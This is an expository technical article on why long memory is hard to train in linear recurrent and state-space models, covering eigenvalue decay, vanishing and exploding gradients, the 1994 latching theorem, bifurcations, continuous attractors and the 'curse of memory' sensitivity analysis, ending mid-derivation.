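# The curse of memory in linear recurrent and state-space models, and the trade-off between latching and gradients

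## Linear recurrences, eigenvalues and training through time

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as text, speech or sensor readings, one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Anything it retains of earlier elements must be stored in that vector. Recurrent networks date from the 1980s and were for decades the usual choice for temporal data. Transformers then displaced them in language modelling. A transformer compares each element directly with the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. That growth has brought recurrence back in a simpler, linear form. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several large language models that now combine linear recurrent layers with the transformer's attention layers.

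Long memory is hard to learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps down the slope of its error. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call one form of this difficulty the "curse of memory", a phrase they borrowed from work on a different problem. The longer a network's memory, the more sensitive its state is to small changes in its parameters. This problem is in addition to an older one, the vanishing gradient. Both problems can be seen in the arithmetic of a network whose state is a single number.

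### A memory of one number

Take the recurrence

h(t+1) = λh(t) + x(t+1)

where h(t) is the state after step t, x(t+1) is the new input and λ is a fixed number that training adjusts. Starting from h(0) = 0, substitution gives h(1) = x(1), then h(2) = λx(1) + x(2), then h(3) = λ²x(1) + λx(2) + x(3), and in general

h(t) = x(t) + λx(t−1) + λ²x(t−2) + … + λ^(t−1) x(1).

An input from k steps ago therefore carries the weight λ^k. When λ is below 1 in magnitude, the weights shrink geometrically and the recurrence is stable, meaning that bounded inputs keep the state bounded. When the magnitude is above 1, the oldest inputs dominate and the state grows without limit. When λ is exactly 1, the state is a running total that keeps every input at full weight, but a steady input makes it grow without limit.

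The factor λ is the eigenvalue of this small system. One measure of the system's memory is the time constant τ, the number of steps over which a weight falls by a factor of e. Solving |λ|^τ = 1/e gives τ = −1/ln|λ|, which is close to 1/(1−|λ|) when |λ| is near 1.

| λ | Time constant (steps) | 1/(1−λ) | Weight of an input after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.000027 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
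| 0.99 | 99.5 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Increasing λ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by less than one per cent but lengthens the memory tenfold. All long memories require λ to be in a narrow range just below 1. In *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) tested their model on Path-X, a benchmark task with sequences of 16,384 steps. A time constant of that length requires λ ≈ 0.99994.

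### From one number to many

A useful network has a state of many numbers, and a matrix A takes the place of λ:

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Bx(t+1)

with a second matrix B that feeds the input into the state. Unrolling works as before, and an input from k steps ago now arrives multiplied by A^k B. Powers of a matrix are opaque, because every coordinate of the state leaks into every other. Diagonalization removes the mixing. One writes A = PΛP⁻¹, where Λ has the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the product A·A = PΛP⁻¹PΛP⁻¹ the inner P⁻¹P cancels, so A^k = PΛ^k P⁻¹. In the new coordinates z = P⁻¹h the recurrence becomes

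z(t+1) = Λz(t) + P⁻¹Bx(t+1)

and each coordinate of z follows the one-number recurrence with its own eigenvalue, untouched by its neighbours. Control engineers call these coordinates modes. A network can have some modes with a time constant of ten steps for recent detail and others with a thousand for distant context.

Some matrices cannot be diagonalized, such as the 2×2 matrix with λ twice on the diagonal and a 1 above it. But an arbitrarily small change to the entries makes them diagonalizable, as Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) note in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*. A designer can therefore make the recurrence diagonal from the start and learn the eigenvalues directly, with almost no loss in what the layer can compute. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) treats the diagonal and dense linear layers as functionally equivalent for this reason.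 This equivalence is algebraic, and it can fail numerically. When Gu and colleagues tried to diagonalize a particular matrix with good memory properties, they found that P would have entries of size up to 2^(4N/3) for a state of N numbers. At N = 64 that is on the order of 10²⁵, far too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to cancel accurately.

Eigenvalues may be complex even when every entry of A is real. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) rotates the plane by a quarter turn at each step, and its eigenvalues are i and −i. In general, a complex eigenvalue has a magnitude r and an angle θ, and its k-th power has magnitude r^k and angle kθ. The magnitude alone determines how fast the memory fades. The angle makes the memory oscillate with a period of 2π/θ steps. For example, a mode with r = 0.99 and θ = 2π/20 completes about five cycles in one time constant. The complex eigenvalues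 of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, and each pair is equivalent to a real 2×2 block that rotates by θ and scales by r. *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models* (2024) presents both the real and complex forms. The complex form is easier to program and needs half as many state variables.

### Training through time

To train a recurrent network one needs the derivative of its error with respect to each parameter. The difficulty is that the same parameter acts at every step. Backpropagation through time deals with this by unrolling the network into a very deep one, with one copy of the update for each time step and the same parameters in every copy, and applying the chain rule to the result. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the outcome as a sum of products. For the error L(t) at step t and a parameter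 θ (the usual letter for parameters, no relation to the angle above),

dL(t)/dθ = ∂L(t)/∂h(t) · Σ over s ≤ t of [ ∂h(t)/∂h(s) · ∂⁺h(s)/∂θ ]

The factor in front measures how the error responds to the current state. Inside the sum, ∂⁺h(s)/∂θ is the direct effect of the parameter at step s, computed as if the previous state h(s−1) were a constant. The remaining factor, ∂h(t)/∂h(s), carries that effect forward from step s to step t. It is itself a product, with one matrix for each step in between:

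∂h(t)/∂h(s) = J(t) · J(t−1) · … · J(s+1), where J(i) = ∂h(i)/∂h(i−1).

Each J(i) is a Jacobian, the table of derivatives of one state with respect to the one before.

In the one-number recurrence everything is explicit. Every Jacobian equals λ, the direct effect of λ at step s is h(s−1), and so

dh(t)/dλ = h(t−1) + λh(t−2) + λ²h(t−3) + …

For t = 3 this gives h(2) + λh(1) = 2λx(1) + x(2), the same result as differentiating the unrolled h(3) directly. Zucchet and Orvieto studied this sum, which is the parameter sensitivity of the state.

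Over a gap of 100 steps, the product of Jacobians is 0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027 if each factor is 0.9, and 1.1^100 ≈ 13,800 if each is 1.1. A *vanishing gradient* is the exponential shrinking of ∂h(t)/∂h(s) as the gap t−s grows, and an *exploding gradient* is its exponential growth. When gradients vanish over long gaps, the total gradient stays nonzero because the terms from recent steps survive. Training therefore keeps improving the network's use of recent inputs, while the contribution of distant ones becomes negligible.

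For a linear recurrence the eigenvalues settle which case applies. Pascanu and colleagues showed that gradients vanish if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix is below 1 in magnitude, and that they can explode only if it is above 1. Older networks also passed the state through a squashing function at each step, and the slope of that function enters every Jacobian. With tanh, whose slope is at most 1, the threshold for the matrix stays at 1; with the logistic sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, it moves to 4. (Their proof for this nonlinear case bounds the norm of the matrix, so strictly speaking it concerns the largest singular value, which can exceed the largest eigenvalue.)

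Hochreiter, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, had worked through the sigmoid case in detail, building on a 1991 diploma thesis. He also showed why two obvious remedies don't work. Larger weights push the units into the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is nearly zero, so the gradient still shrinks. A larger learning rate scales near and distant contributions equally, so their ratio doesn't change. In practice, training could fail even at short delays. In one task he reports, a network received one of two symbols, then a fixed run of other symbols, and had to reproduce the first symbol at the end. Real-time recurrent learning, which computes the gradient forwards in time, solved it in up to 78 per cent of trials at a delay of 4 steps and in none at a delay of 10. Backpropagation through time failed in every trial at a delay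 of 100.

Exploding gradients turned out to be easier to handle than vanishing ones. Pascanu and colleagues proposed rescaling the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a threshold, which prevents a single step from changing the parameters too much. But rescaling cannot recover a distant contribution that has already become negligible relative to the recent ones.

### State-space layers

The linear recurrences in current use are part of state-space models (SSMs). An SSM in this sense is a deep network whose layers carry information through time by a recurrence that is linear in the state, with nonlinear functions between the layers. In the deep version of S4, an early SSM, each layer consists of the recurrence followed by a pointwise nonlinearity and a linear map (*Memory Determines Learning Direction*, 2025).

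Making a recurrence linear in time makes it faster to compute. Applying h → λh + a and then h → λh + b has the same effect as the single linear update h → λ²h + (λa + b). A processor can therefore merge neighbouring updates in parallel, then merge the results in the same way, and cover 16,384 steps in about 14 rounds. The nonlinearities between layers seem to compensate for the lack of one in the recurrence. When Orvieto and colleagues removed the tanh from the recurrence of a six-layer network and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 43.9 to 50.4 per cent on ListOps, a task from the Long Range Arena benchmark of long sequences, and by smaller amounts on three other tasks. On the two hardest tasks both versions stayed at chance, so linearity alone did not produce long memory.

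Many SSMs start from an equation in continuous time,

h′(t) = Ah(t) + Bx(t)

in which h′ is the rate of change of the state. To run it on a sequence one picks a step size Δ and treats the input as constant during each step, an assumption known as zero-order hold. The equation then has an exact solution from one step to the next:

h(t+1) = exp(ΔA) h(t) + A⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I) B x(t+1).

For a single mode with coefficient a, the discrete eigenvalue is λ = exp(Δa). Any a with a negative real part gives |λ| < 1, so stability is easy to guarantee. The input is multiplied by (exp(Δa) − 1)/a, which is close to Δ when Δ is small. With a = −1/2 and Δ = 0.001, the eigenvalue is about 0.9995, the time constant is 2,000 steps and the input factor is about 0.001. Halving Δ doubles the time constant and halves the input factor, so in these models Δ controls both how long a mode retains information and how strongly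 it responds to new input.

Lahoti and colleagues tabulate how implementations differ. The original S4 uses the bilinear rule, which replaces exp(Δa) by (1 + Δa/2)/(1 − Δa/2), while the released code of the first two Mamba models keeps the exponential and multiplies the input simply by Δ. At the values just given, the bilinear and exponential eigenvalues differ by about 10⁻¹¹. Orvieto and colleagues found that multiplying the input by Δ performed about as well as the exact expression in S4D, a diagonal version of S4.

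Three of these models matter most for the relation between memory and trainability.

S4, by Gu, Goel and Ré, starts from a matrix A derived from HiPPO, a theory of how a fixed-size state can best summarise a signal's history. Since that matrix cannot safely be diagonalized, S4 stores it, in suitable coordinates, as a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction. During training, S4 computes the weights of all past inputs at once and applies them as a convolution. Zucchet and Orvieto count S4 among the diagonal recurrences, but strictly speaking only successors such as S4D and S5 are diagonal.

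Orvieto and colleagues arrived at the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) by altering an ordinary recurrent network one piece at a time. The LRU drops the continuous equation and directly learns the magnitude and angle of its complex eigenvalues. A separate factor scales the input to each mode. Its accuracy on the Long Range Arena was close to that of S4 and its relatives.

In *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), the layer computes Δ, B and C (the matrix that reads the output from the state) from the current input. A is diagonal and, by default, real. The eigenvalue exp(Δa) changes with Δ at each step and acts as a gate. A large Δ clears the state and writes the current input, while a small Δ keeps the state and nearly ignores the input. The weight of an old input is the product of all the eigenvalues since then, rather than a power of a single λ.

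In a linear recurrence with a fixed eigenvalue λ, the factor λ^k scales both the effect of an input on the state k steps later and the error propagated back over those k steps. An eigenvalue of 0.999 carries both across hundreds of steps. The trace of the input still fades, though, so this is weaker than latching, which stores a definite bit that later inputs cannot erase. An eigenvalue close to 1 also makes the state highly sensitive to the exact value of λ. A further question is whether gradient descent can train a network to hold information for a long time.

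## Why storing a bit robustly makes gradients vanish

The classical answer concerns the simplest memory, a single bit held for as long as a task requires. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) listed three requirements for a recurrent system that learns to use such a memory. The system must store information for an arbitrary duration. It must resist noise, which for them included any part of the input irrelevant to the correct output. And training must find its parameters in a reasonable time. They argued that a system that meets the first two requirements cannot be trained by gradient descent once the delay is long enough.

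They tested *latching*, their term for storing such a bit, with a minimal task. A system reads a sequence of length T that belongs to one of two classes. The first L elements determine the class, the rest are Gaussian noise, and the system must give the class at the end.

To solve this task, a network has to recognise the class and then store the result. Bengio and colleagues tested only the storage. They fed the memory L numbers that gradient descent could set freely, followed by noise. In a complete network, a module would compute these numbers from the actual input, and it would receive the same error signal as the free numbers. So if gradient descent can't find suitable free numbers, it can't train the module either.

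### One neuron with two resting states

Their memory was a single neuron with a connection to itself:

a(t) = w·tanh(a(t−1)) + h(t), with output x(t) = tanh(a(t))

where w is the weight of the self-connection and h(t) is the input. Without input, the neuron rests wherever a = w·tanh(a). Zero is always a solution. The curve w·tanh(a) has slope w at zero and flattens out on both sides, so for w ≤ 1 it meets the line a nowhere else. For w > 1 it starts out steeper than the line and crosses it once on each side. At w = 1.25 the crossings are at a ≈ ±0.89, which gives outputs of ±0.71. Any positive starting value converges to the upper resting state and any negative one to the lower, so the sign of the state is the stored bit.

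A large input, kept up for a few steps, writes the bit. Small inputs cannot erase it, however long they last, provided their magnitude stays below a threshold h*. The threshold follows from the worst case, a steady input −h acting on a positive state. As h grows, the curve w·tanh(a) − h sinks until it only just touches the line a, and beyond that point the positive resting state no longer exists. Where the curve touches the line their slopes are equal, so w(1 − tanh²a) = 1. Solving for tanh a and substituting gives

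h* = √(w(w−1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w)

which is 0.078 at w = 1.25.

The same slope also scales the gradient at each step. At the resting state, a small change in a(t−1) changes a(t) by the factor w(1 − x²) = 1.25 × (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.62. Over 20 steps the factor is 0.62²⁰ ≈ 0.00007, even though the bit is still intact and would remain so after 20,000 steps.

| Weight w | Stored output | Noise threshold h* | Slope at the resting state | Gradient left after 20 steps |
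|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | ±0.37 | 0.007 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.078 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.21 | 0.39 | about 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 0.17 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A larger weight protects the bit better because it moves the resting states out to where tanh is flat. This flatness reduces the effect of disturbances, but it also shrinks the derivatives. With w = 1.05, a useful gradient remains after 20 steps, but a steady input of 0.01 is enough to erase the memory.

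### The general argument

The theorems cover any system of the form a(t) = M(a(t−1)) + u(t), where the state a is now a vector, M is a differentiable map and u is the input. Systems whose inputs enter differently fit this form once the state includes a copy of the input. To store a bit, the designer picks a region of states, encodes the bit as whether the state is inside or outside it, and makes the dynamics keep the state inside. The natural choice is a region around an attractor.

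Bengio and colleagues assumed a *hyperbolic attractor*, which is a set of states X that M maps onto itself and where all eigenvalues of the Jacobian M′ are below 1 in magnitude at every point. Its *basin of attraction* contains every state that converges to X under repeated application of M. A state in the basin can still be easy to dislodge, so they defined the *reduced attracting set* Γ(X) as the part of the basin where the Jacobians of M and all its iterates have only eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude. A system is *robustly latched* to X for as long as its state stays in Γ(X) under the inputs it receives.

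In the neuron with w = 1.25, the basin of the upper resting state consists of all positive a. The slope 1.25(1 − tanh²a) is below 1 only for a > 0.48, and a state above 0.48 stays above it when there is no input. So Γ is the region a > 0.48. States between 0 and 0.48 are in the basin but are not securely held.

A small ball around the current state can represent the uncertainty due to noise. Bengio and colleagues proved that if the norm of M′ exceeds 1 throughout a neighbourhood of a state, some nearby state moves further away from it in the next step. They concluded that the ball grows exponentially outside Γ. At a = 0.05 in the neuron, the slope is just under 1.25, so a disturbance of 0.01 grows by about a quarter at each step. A disturbance of −0.06 puts the state in the wrong basin at once.

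Inside Γ, small enough inputs keep the state within a fixed distance of its undisturbed trajectory. Suppose the norm of M′ is below some λ < 1 everywhere in a ball of radius d around that trajectory, and every input is smaller than (1 − λ)d. If the state is within d of the trajectory now, then after one step it is within λd + (1 − λ)d = d, so it never leaves the ball. For the neuron, slopes in a ball of radius 0.2 around the resting state reach 0.81, so inputs of up to 0.039 are safe. This is half the exact threshold of 0.078 because the proof assumes the largest slope in the ball at every step.

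While the system is robustly latched, the Jacobian of every step shrinks differences between nearby states. This contraction dampens noise, but it also shrinks the gradient, because the product of these Jacobians carries the gradient back from time t to time 0. The product tends to zero as t grows, and near the attractor it does so exponentially.

The proof has a small gap for systems with more than one dimension. The definitions constrain eigenvalues, but the proofs use norms, and eigenvalues below 1 do not guarantee that a product of different matrices shrinks. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have only zero eigenvalues, yet their product has an eigenvalue of 4. The conclusion still holds near a single fixed point, because one can choose coordinates in which the norm is also below 1.

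In a latched system, recent steps therefore dominate the gradient with respect to the weights. Some change in the weights might have sent an early state into the other basin and corrected the answer, but the gradient does not reflect this, because it measures the effect of infinitesimal changes and only a finite change flips a latched bit.

Bengio and colleagues illustrated the resulting problem with two modules, A, which detects an event, and B, which stores it. Before B learns to store anything, A's early output hardly affects the final error, so A has nothing to learn from. Once B stores events reliably, the gradient reaching A points in the right direction but is vanishingly small.

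They extended the result in several ways. If only some of a network's units latch, gradients can still flow through the others, but the weights that govern detecting and storing the event remain hard to train. If the state jumps rapidly from one hyperbolic attractor to another, as in a network that imitates a finite-state machine, the product of Jacobians still shrinks. Gradients would not vanish if the state stayed exactly on the boundary between two basins. In the neuron that boundary is a = 0, where the slope is 1.25 and the derivative grows to about 87 in 20 steps. But any noise moves the state off the boundary, so this case will hardly ever arise. They left the question open for chaotic attractors.

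### What failed in training

In their first experiment on the neuron, Bengio and colleagues used L = 3 and T = 20 and trained both the weight w and the free inputs. The target output was 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. They ran 18 trials for each combination of initial weight and noise variance, and training rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the initial weight was small. In another experiment, they fixed the noise variance at 0.2 and the weight at 1.25, trained only the inputs, and varied T. Finding a solution became extremely difficult for long sequences, even though the weight already gave the neuron two resting states and training only had to find inputs of the right sign.

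This is weaker evidence for vanishing gradients than it seems, because the noise can erase the stored bit. A variance of 0.2 means a standard deviation of 0.45, nearly six times the threshold of 0.078 at that weight. Starting from the resting state, a single draw of the noise reverses the sign about 2% of the time, and smaller draws can add up to the same effect. Over a long sequence the neuron will often lose the bit, whatever the initial inputs. Some of the failures must therefore come from losing the bit rather than from vanishing gradients, so the case for the trade-off has to rest mainly on the theorem.

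They also compared optimization methods on three toy problems: the latch task, classifying noisy sequences by their opening elements, and parity, which is determining whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Standard backpropagation got worse as the sequences grew longer. Two variants that rescale each step by the curvature of the error did better, but they also got worse with length. Simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients, performed well on all three problems but needed about ten times as much training.

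The most telling result came from discrete error propagation, which replaces tanh with a hard threshold and sends back an error signal of fixed size. The method draws the signal's sign at random so that the average is correct, and the signal does not shrink as it travels back around the loop. Discrete error propagation did reasonably well at all sequence lengths and, apart from simulated annealing, was the only method to solve parity. Both methods that solved parity use finite changes, as expected if the problem comes from using infinitesimal ones. Bengio and colleagues called these results very preliminary.

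They concluded that gradient descent becomes increasingly inefficient as the delay grows, not that training must fail. For example, starting with short sequences quickly brought the weights into the right region on the latch and parity tasks. The remedy that prevailed was the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) introduced in *Long Short-Term Memory* to address decaying error signals. It kept gradient descent but changed the recurrent unit.

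### Where one attractor becomes two

A stable linear system cannot latch in this sense. Bengio and colleagues note in passing that its only attractor is a fixed point at the origin. In the one-number recurrence with |λ| < 1, two different states that receive the same inputs differ after k steps by λ^k times their original difference. They end up in the same place, and no second attractor exists to represent the other value of the bit. In the neuron, the flattening of tanh is what makes two resting states possible. (Whether deep networks built from linear recurrences can hold discrete states by other means is a separate question.)

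The neuron is in a similar position when w is below 1. It has one resting state, at zero, and forgets. At w = 1 the slope at zero is exactly 1. When w is slightly above 1, zero becomes unstable and two stable resting states split off from it, with outputs close to ±√(3(w−1)). This is a *bifurcation*, a qualitative change caused by a smooth change in a parameter. If training starts with a small weight, w has to rise past 1 before the neuron can latch.

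Near the crossing, small changes in the weight have large effects. Differentiating x = tanh(wx) gives

dx/dw = x(1 − x²) / (1 − w(1 − x²))

for the resting output. This is 0.92 at w = 1.25 but 8.4 at w = 1.01, and it grows without bound as w approaches 1 from above.

Doya (1992), in *Bifurcations in the learning of recurrent neural networks*, linked bifurcations to failures of training. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, credit him as the first to point out that even a network of one sigmoid unit can pass through bifurcations as its parameters adapt. The error may then jump. In some cases the target output is unreachable in principle, because the network's behaviour changes discontinuously and skips over it.

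Pascanu and colleagues took up his example, a unit with a self-connection of weight 5 and an adjustable bias b. If the squashing function is the logistic sigmoid, this unit is equivalent to the tanh neuron. At b = −2.5, halving the state turns the fixed-point equation into a = 1.25·tanh(a). Moving the bias away from −2.5 has the same effect as a steady input. The unit has two attractors only for b between about −2.66 and −2.34, and one of them disappears at each end of that range.

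Doya had conjectured that crossing such a bifurcation makes gradients explode. Pascanu and colleagues argued that crossing one is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. It is not sufficient because a state already in the basin of the surviving attractor is unaffected when the other attractor disappears. It is also not necessary, since changing b between the two bifurcations shifts the boundary between the basins. A minute change in b can then put a state close to this boundary on the other side, and many steps later it will be at the other attractor. The gradient can therefore explode at any b in this range, not just at the two values where bifurcations occur. Together with the 1994 theorem, this means that gradients vanish when a bit is securely stored and explode when it is about to flip.

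They also objected that the 1994 analysis treats input after the bit is stored as bounded noise, whereas in practice inputs are supposed to drive the state and sometimes push it out of a basin. Their own version includes each input in the map, so a different map applies at each step.

Eisenmann and colleagues later proved a direct link between bifurcations and gradients for networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive values on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. In one type of bifurcation, a stable fixed point moves to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1, and the gradient of the error grows without limit. In another, the fixed point runs into a border between two linear pieces of the map, and the gradient goes to zero. They describe the observational evidence as mixed. One earlier group found no connection between bifurcations and jumps in performance, while another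 measured large gradients at bifurcation boundaries.

### Memories without a hyperbolic attractor

The weakest premise in the 1994 argument is hyperbolicity. Information can persist in a system whose attractor does not contract differences in every direction. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) examines which of these systems keep gradients from vanishing.

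Their measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the logarithm of a small disturbance's size grows over a very long time. A negative exponent means the gradient vanishes in that direction, and a positive one means it explodes. If the exponent is zero, the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes exponentially. The latched neuron at w = 1.25 has an exponent of ln 0.62 ≈ −0.48 per step. A linear recurrence with λ = 0.999 has an exponent of about −0.001, so its gradient also vanishes in the end, but about 480 times more slowly.

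A *continuous attractor* is a line, ring or surface made up entirely of resting states, and it has exponents of zero. Disturbances that push the state off it die out, while disturbances along it persist. Neuroscientists use such attractors to model memory of continuous quantities such as eye position or the direction an animal is facing.

Park and colleagues stress that the continuum of resting states is fragile. Almost any change to the weights, however small, destroys it, and every training step changes the weights. A network can avoid this if none of its trainable parameters can disturb the continuum, which is how they interpret the original LSTM.

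Park and colleagues propose the stable *limit cycle*, a closed orbit to which a continuous-time system returns after disturbances. Suppose the state x obeys dx/dt = f(x). Differentiating this equation shows that the velocity dx/dt obeys the same linear equation as a small disturbance of the orbit. The velocity repeats every cycle, so a disturbance along the orbit neither grows nor dies out. It permanently shifts the system's phase, or position in the cycle. Unlike a ring of resting states, a limit cycle survives small changes in the weights. A network of n neurons can contain up to n/2 independent oscillators, each of which preserves one phase. If their periods have no common multiple, the combined motion never repeats exactly and is called quasi-periodic. Park and colleagues conjecture that periodic and quasi-periodic attractors are the only structures that both keep gradients from vanishing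 and survive small changes in the weights.

This is less secure for several oscillators than for a single cycle, because oscillators that influence each other can lock into a common rhythm, leaving one free phase instead of several.

Bengio and colleagues claimed that gradients also vanish for periodic attractors, since a periodic attractor observed once per period looks like a stable fixed point. This does not contradict the limit-cycle case, because they were discussing discrete time, where a periodic attractor is a finite set of points. The state settles on one of these points at each step, and a small shift dies out. In continuous time, a limit cycle is a curve of possible phases. When the cycle is observed once per period, every point on the curve is a fixed point with one eigenvalue exactly equal to 1, so the attractor is not hyperbolic.

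All these exceptions are vulnerable to noise in the state, which the emphasis on weights tends to obscure. Park and colleagues distinguish noise in the state from noise in the parameters, and they require a good memory to be robust to parameter noise. The 1994 requirement concerned noise in the input, which acts on the state. By definition, disturbances of the state persist in any direction in which gradients persist. On a line of resting states, T independent disturbances of standard deviation σ add up to an error of about σ√T, and the phase of an oscillator drifts in the same way. With σ = 0.01 radians per step, the phase is off by about one radian after 10,000 steps. Continuous attractors and limit cycles are therefore consistent with the theorem, because their gradients persist only in directions where they lack the noise resistance it assumes.

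The fragility of continuous attractors is less serious than it first appears. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) studied what remains after a small change in the weights destroys a continuous attractor. In a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, random changes to the weights reduced the ring of resting states to between 2 and 12 isolated points. But the ring itself persisted as a path that the state returned to quickly and then drifted along slowly. An existing theorem on the persistence of such surfaces guarantees this for small changes, as long as the original attractor is bounded and pulls in nearby states strongly enough. The speed of the drift is proportional to the size of the change. If a task needs a memory of tens of seconds, a drift that takes 1,000 seconds does no practical harm.

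Their simplest example has two neurons that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂), dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every point on the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1 between the axes is a resting state, with eigenvalue 0 along the segment and −2 across it. (An eigenvalue of 0 in continuous time corresponds to λ = 1.) If the strength of the inhibition changes from 1 to 1 − δ, the eigenvalue along the segment becomes −δ and the state drifts towards the middle. If it changes to 1 + δ, the eigenvalue becomes +δ and the state drifts away from the middle to one of two stable ends, so the system latches, but slowly. When the inhibition is too weak by 0.01, a stored value decays with a time constant of 100, practically the same as in a linear recurrence with λ = 0.99. A time constant of 1,000 requires the inhibition to be within 0.001 of 1, so the precision that the weights need rises in proportion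 to the length of the memory.

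## Why long memory makes the state sensitive to its parameters

The weights of a continuous attractor need more precision the longer the memory has to last. Zucchet and Orvieto found the same demand in the one-number linear recurrence, even where it is stable. This is the curse of memory in their sense: as λ approaches 1, a given small change in λ moves the state further and further. (The phrase originally described how many states a model needs to approximate a slowly fading memory.)

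### The input, filtered twice

Differentiating the recurrence h(t+1) = λh(t) + x(t+1) with respect to λ gives, by the product rule,

dh(t+1)/dλ = λ · dh(t)/dλ + h(t).

This has the same form as the original recurrence, with h in place of the input. The recurrence is a low-pass filter that smooths its input over roughly one time constant, so the sensitivity dh/dλ is the input filtered twice.

Written out as sums over k = 0, 1, 2, …, the state and its sensitivity are

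h(t) = Σ λ^k x(t−k) and dh(t)/dλ = Σ k λ^(k−1) x(t−k).

The extra factor k appears because the recurrence has multiplied an input from k steps ago by λ exactly k times, and a change in λ alters each multiplication. At λ = 0.99, an input from 100 steps ago has a weight of 0.37 in the state but 37 in the sensitivity. The sensitivity weight kλ^(k−1) peaks when k is about one time constant, so the sensitivity depends mostly on inputs of roughly that age. As λ approaches 1, more inputs contribute to the sensitivity and their weights increase.

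### How large the sensitivity becomes

Zucchet and Orvieto measured the typical size of both quantities by their second moments, the averages of their squares. They assumed that the recurrence has run forever and that the input's statistics do not change over time. The average product of two inputs, R(Δ) = E[x(t)x(t+Δ)], then depends only on the distance Δ between them.

Squaring the sum for h produces a double sum of terms λ^(n+m) R(n−m). The terms with n = m add up to R(0)/(1−λ²). The terms with n = m + Δ add up to λ^Δ R(Δ)/(1−λ²), and so do those with m = n + Δ. Hence

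E[h²] = 1/(1−λ²) · [ R(0) + 2 Σ λ^Δ R(Δ) ]

with the sum over Δ = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

For the sensitivity, the double sum has terms nm·λ^(n+m−2) R(n−m). Zucchet and Orvieto derive it from the previous sum with a trick. They write α^n β^m instead of λ^(n+m) and differentiate once with respect to α and once with respect to β, which produces the factors n and m. Then they set α and β equal to λ. The result is

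E[(dh/dλ)²] = (1+λ²)/(1−λ²)³ · [ R(0) + 2 Σ λ^Δ R(Δ) ] + 2/(1−λ²)² · Σ Δ λ^Δ R(Δ).

(Their appendix repeats the formula for complex λ with (1−|λ|)³ in the denominator, a misprint for (1−|λ|²)³.)

If the inputs are independent with variance 1, only the R(0) term remains, and the second moments are 1/(1−λ²) for the state and (1+λ²)/(1−λ²)³ for the sensitivity. At the other extreme, a constant input of 1 drives the state to 1/(1−λ). The sensitivity is the derivative of this value with respect to λ, 1/(1−λ)², so its second moment is 1/(1−λ)⁴.

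| λ | State, independent inputs | Sensitivity, independent inputs | State, constant input | Sensitivity, constant input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 264 | 100 | 10⁴ |
| 0.99 | 50 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 0.999 | 500 | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10¹² |

With independent inputs, a tenfold increase in the time constant multiplies the state's second moment by about ten and the sensitivity's by about a thousand. Both grow faster with constant inputs, which accumulate instead of partly cancelling. Most real sequences lie in between, since neighbouring elements tend to be similar. For example, if the input autocovariance is R(Δ) = 0.9^Δ, the sensitivity's second moment at λ = 0.99 is 4.7 million, about 19 times its value for independent inputs.

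Part of this growth reflects a larger state. With independent inputs, the typical sensitivity divided by the typical state is √(1+λ²)/(1−λ²), or roughly 0.7 time constants. At λ = 0.99 this ratio is 71, so a change of 0.001 in λ shifts the state by about 7% of its typical size. At λ = 0.999, a change of 0.0001 has the same effect. Scaling down the input would keep the state small but would not change this relative sensitivity.

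As λ approaches 1, the gradients for the layer's other weights and for its input also grow, but more slowly than the gradient for λ. If the input enters through a weight b, as in h(t+1) = λh(t) + bx(t+1), the derivative of the state with respect to b is the input filtered once. Errors propagated back to the input also pass through the filter once, in reverse time.

### Why this is not an exploding gradient

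In the stable recurrence, the derivative ∂h(t)/∂h(s) is λ^(t−s), which never exceeds 1 in magnitude and so cannot explode. The state is still highly sensitive to λ, because λ acts at every step and the effects of changing it add up.

The two problems also depend differently on sequence length. With a constant input of 1 and λ = 0.99, the sensitivity levels off at 10,000 as the sequence gets longer. With λ = 1.01, it reaches about 1.9 billion after 1,000 steps and keeps growing exponentially.

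Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Distant Gradients Need Not Be Reliable*, analysed how sensitivity builds up over a run of finite length. They study forecasting models that feed their own predictions back in as input, so that the same parameters act at every step of the forecast. In a simplified version, the sensitivity z follows

z(k+1) = a·z(k) + μ + ε(k)

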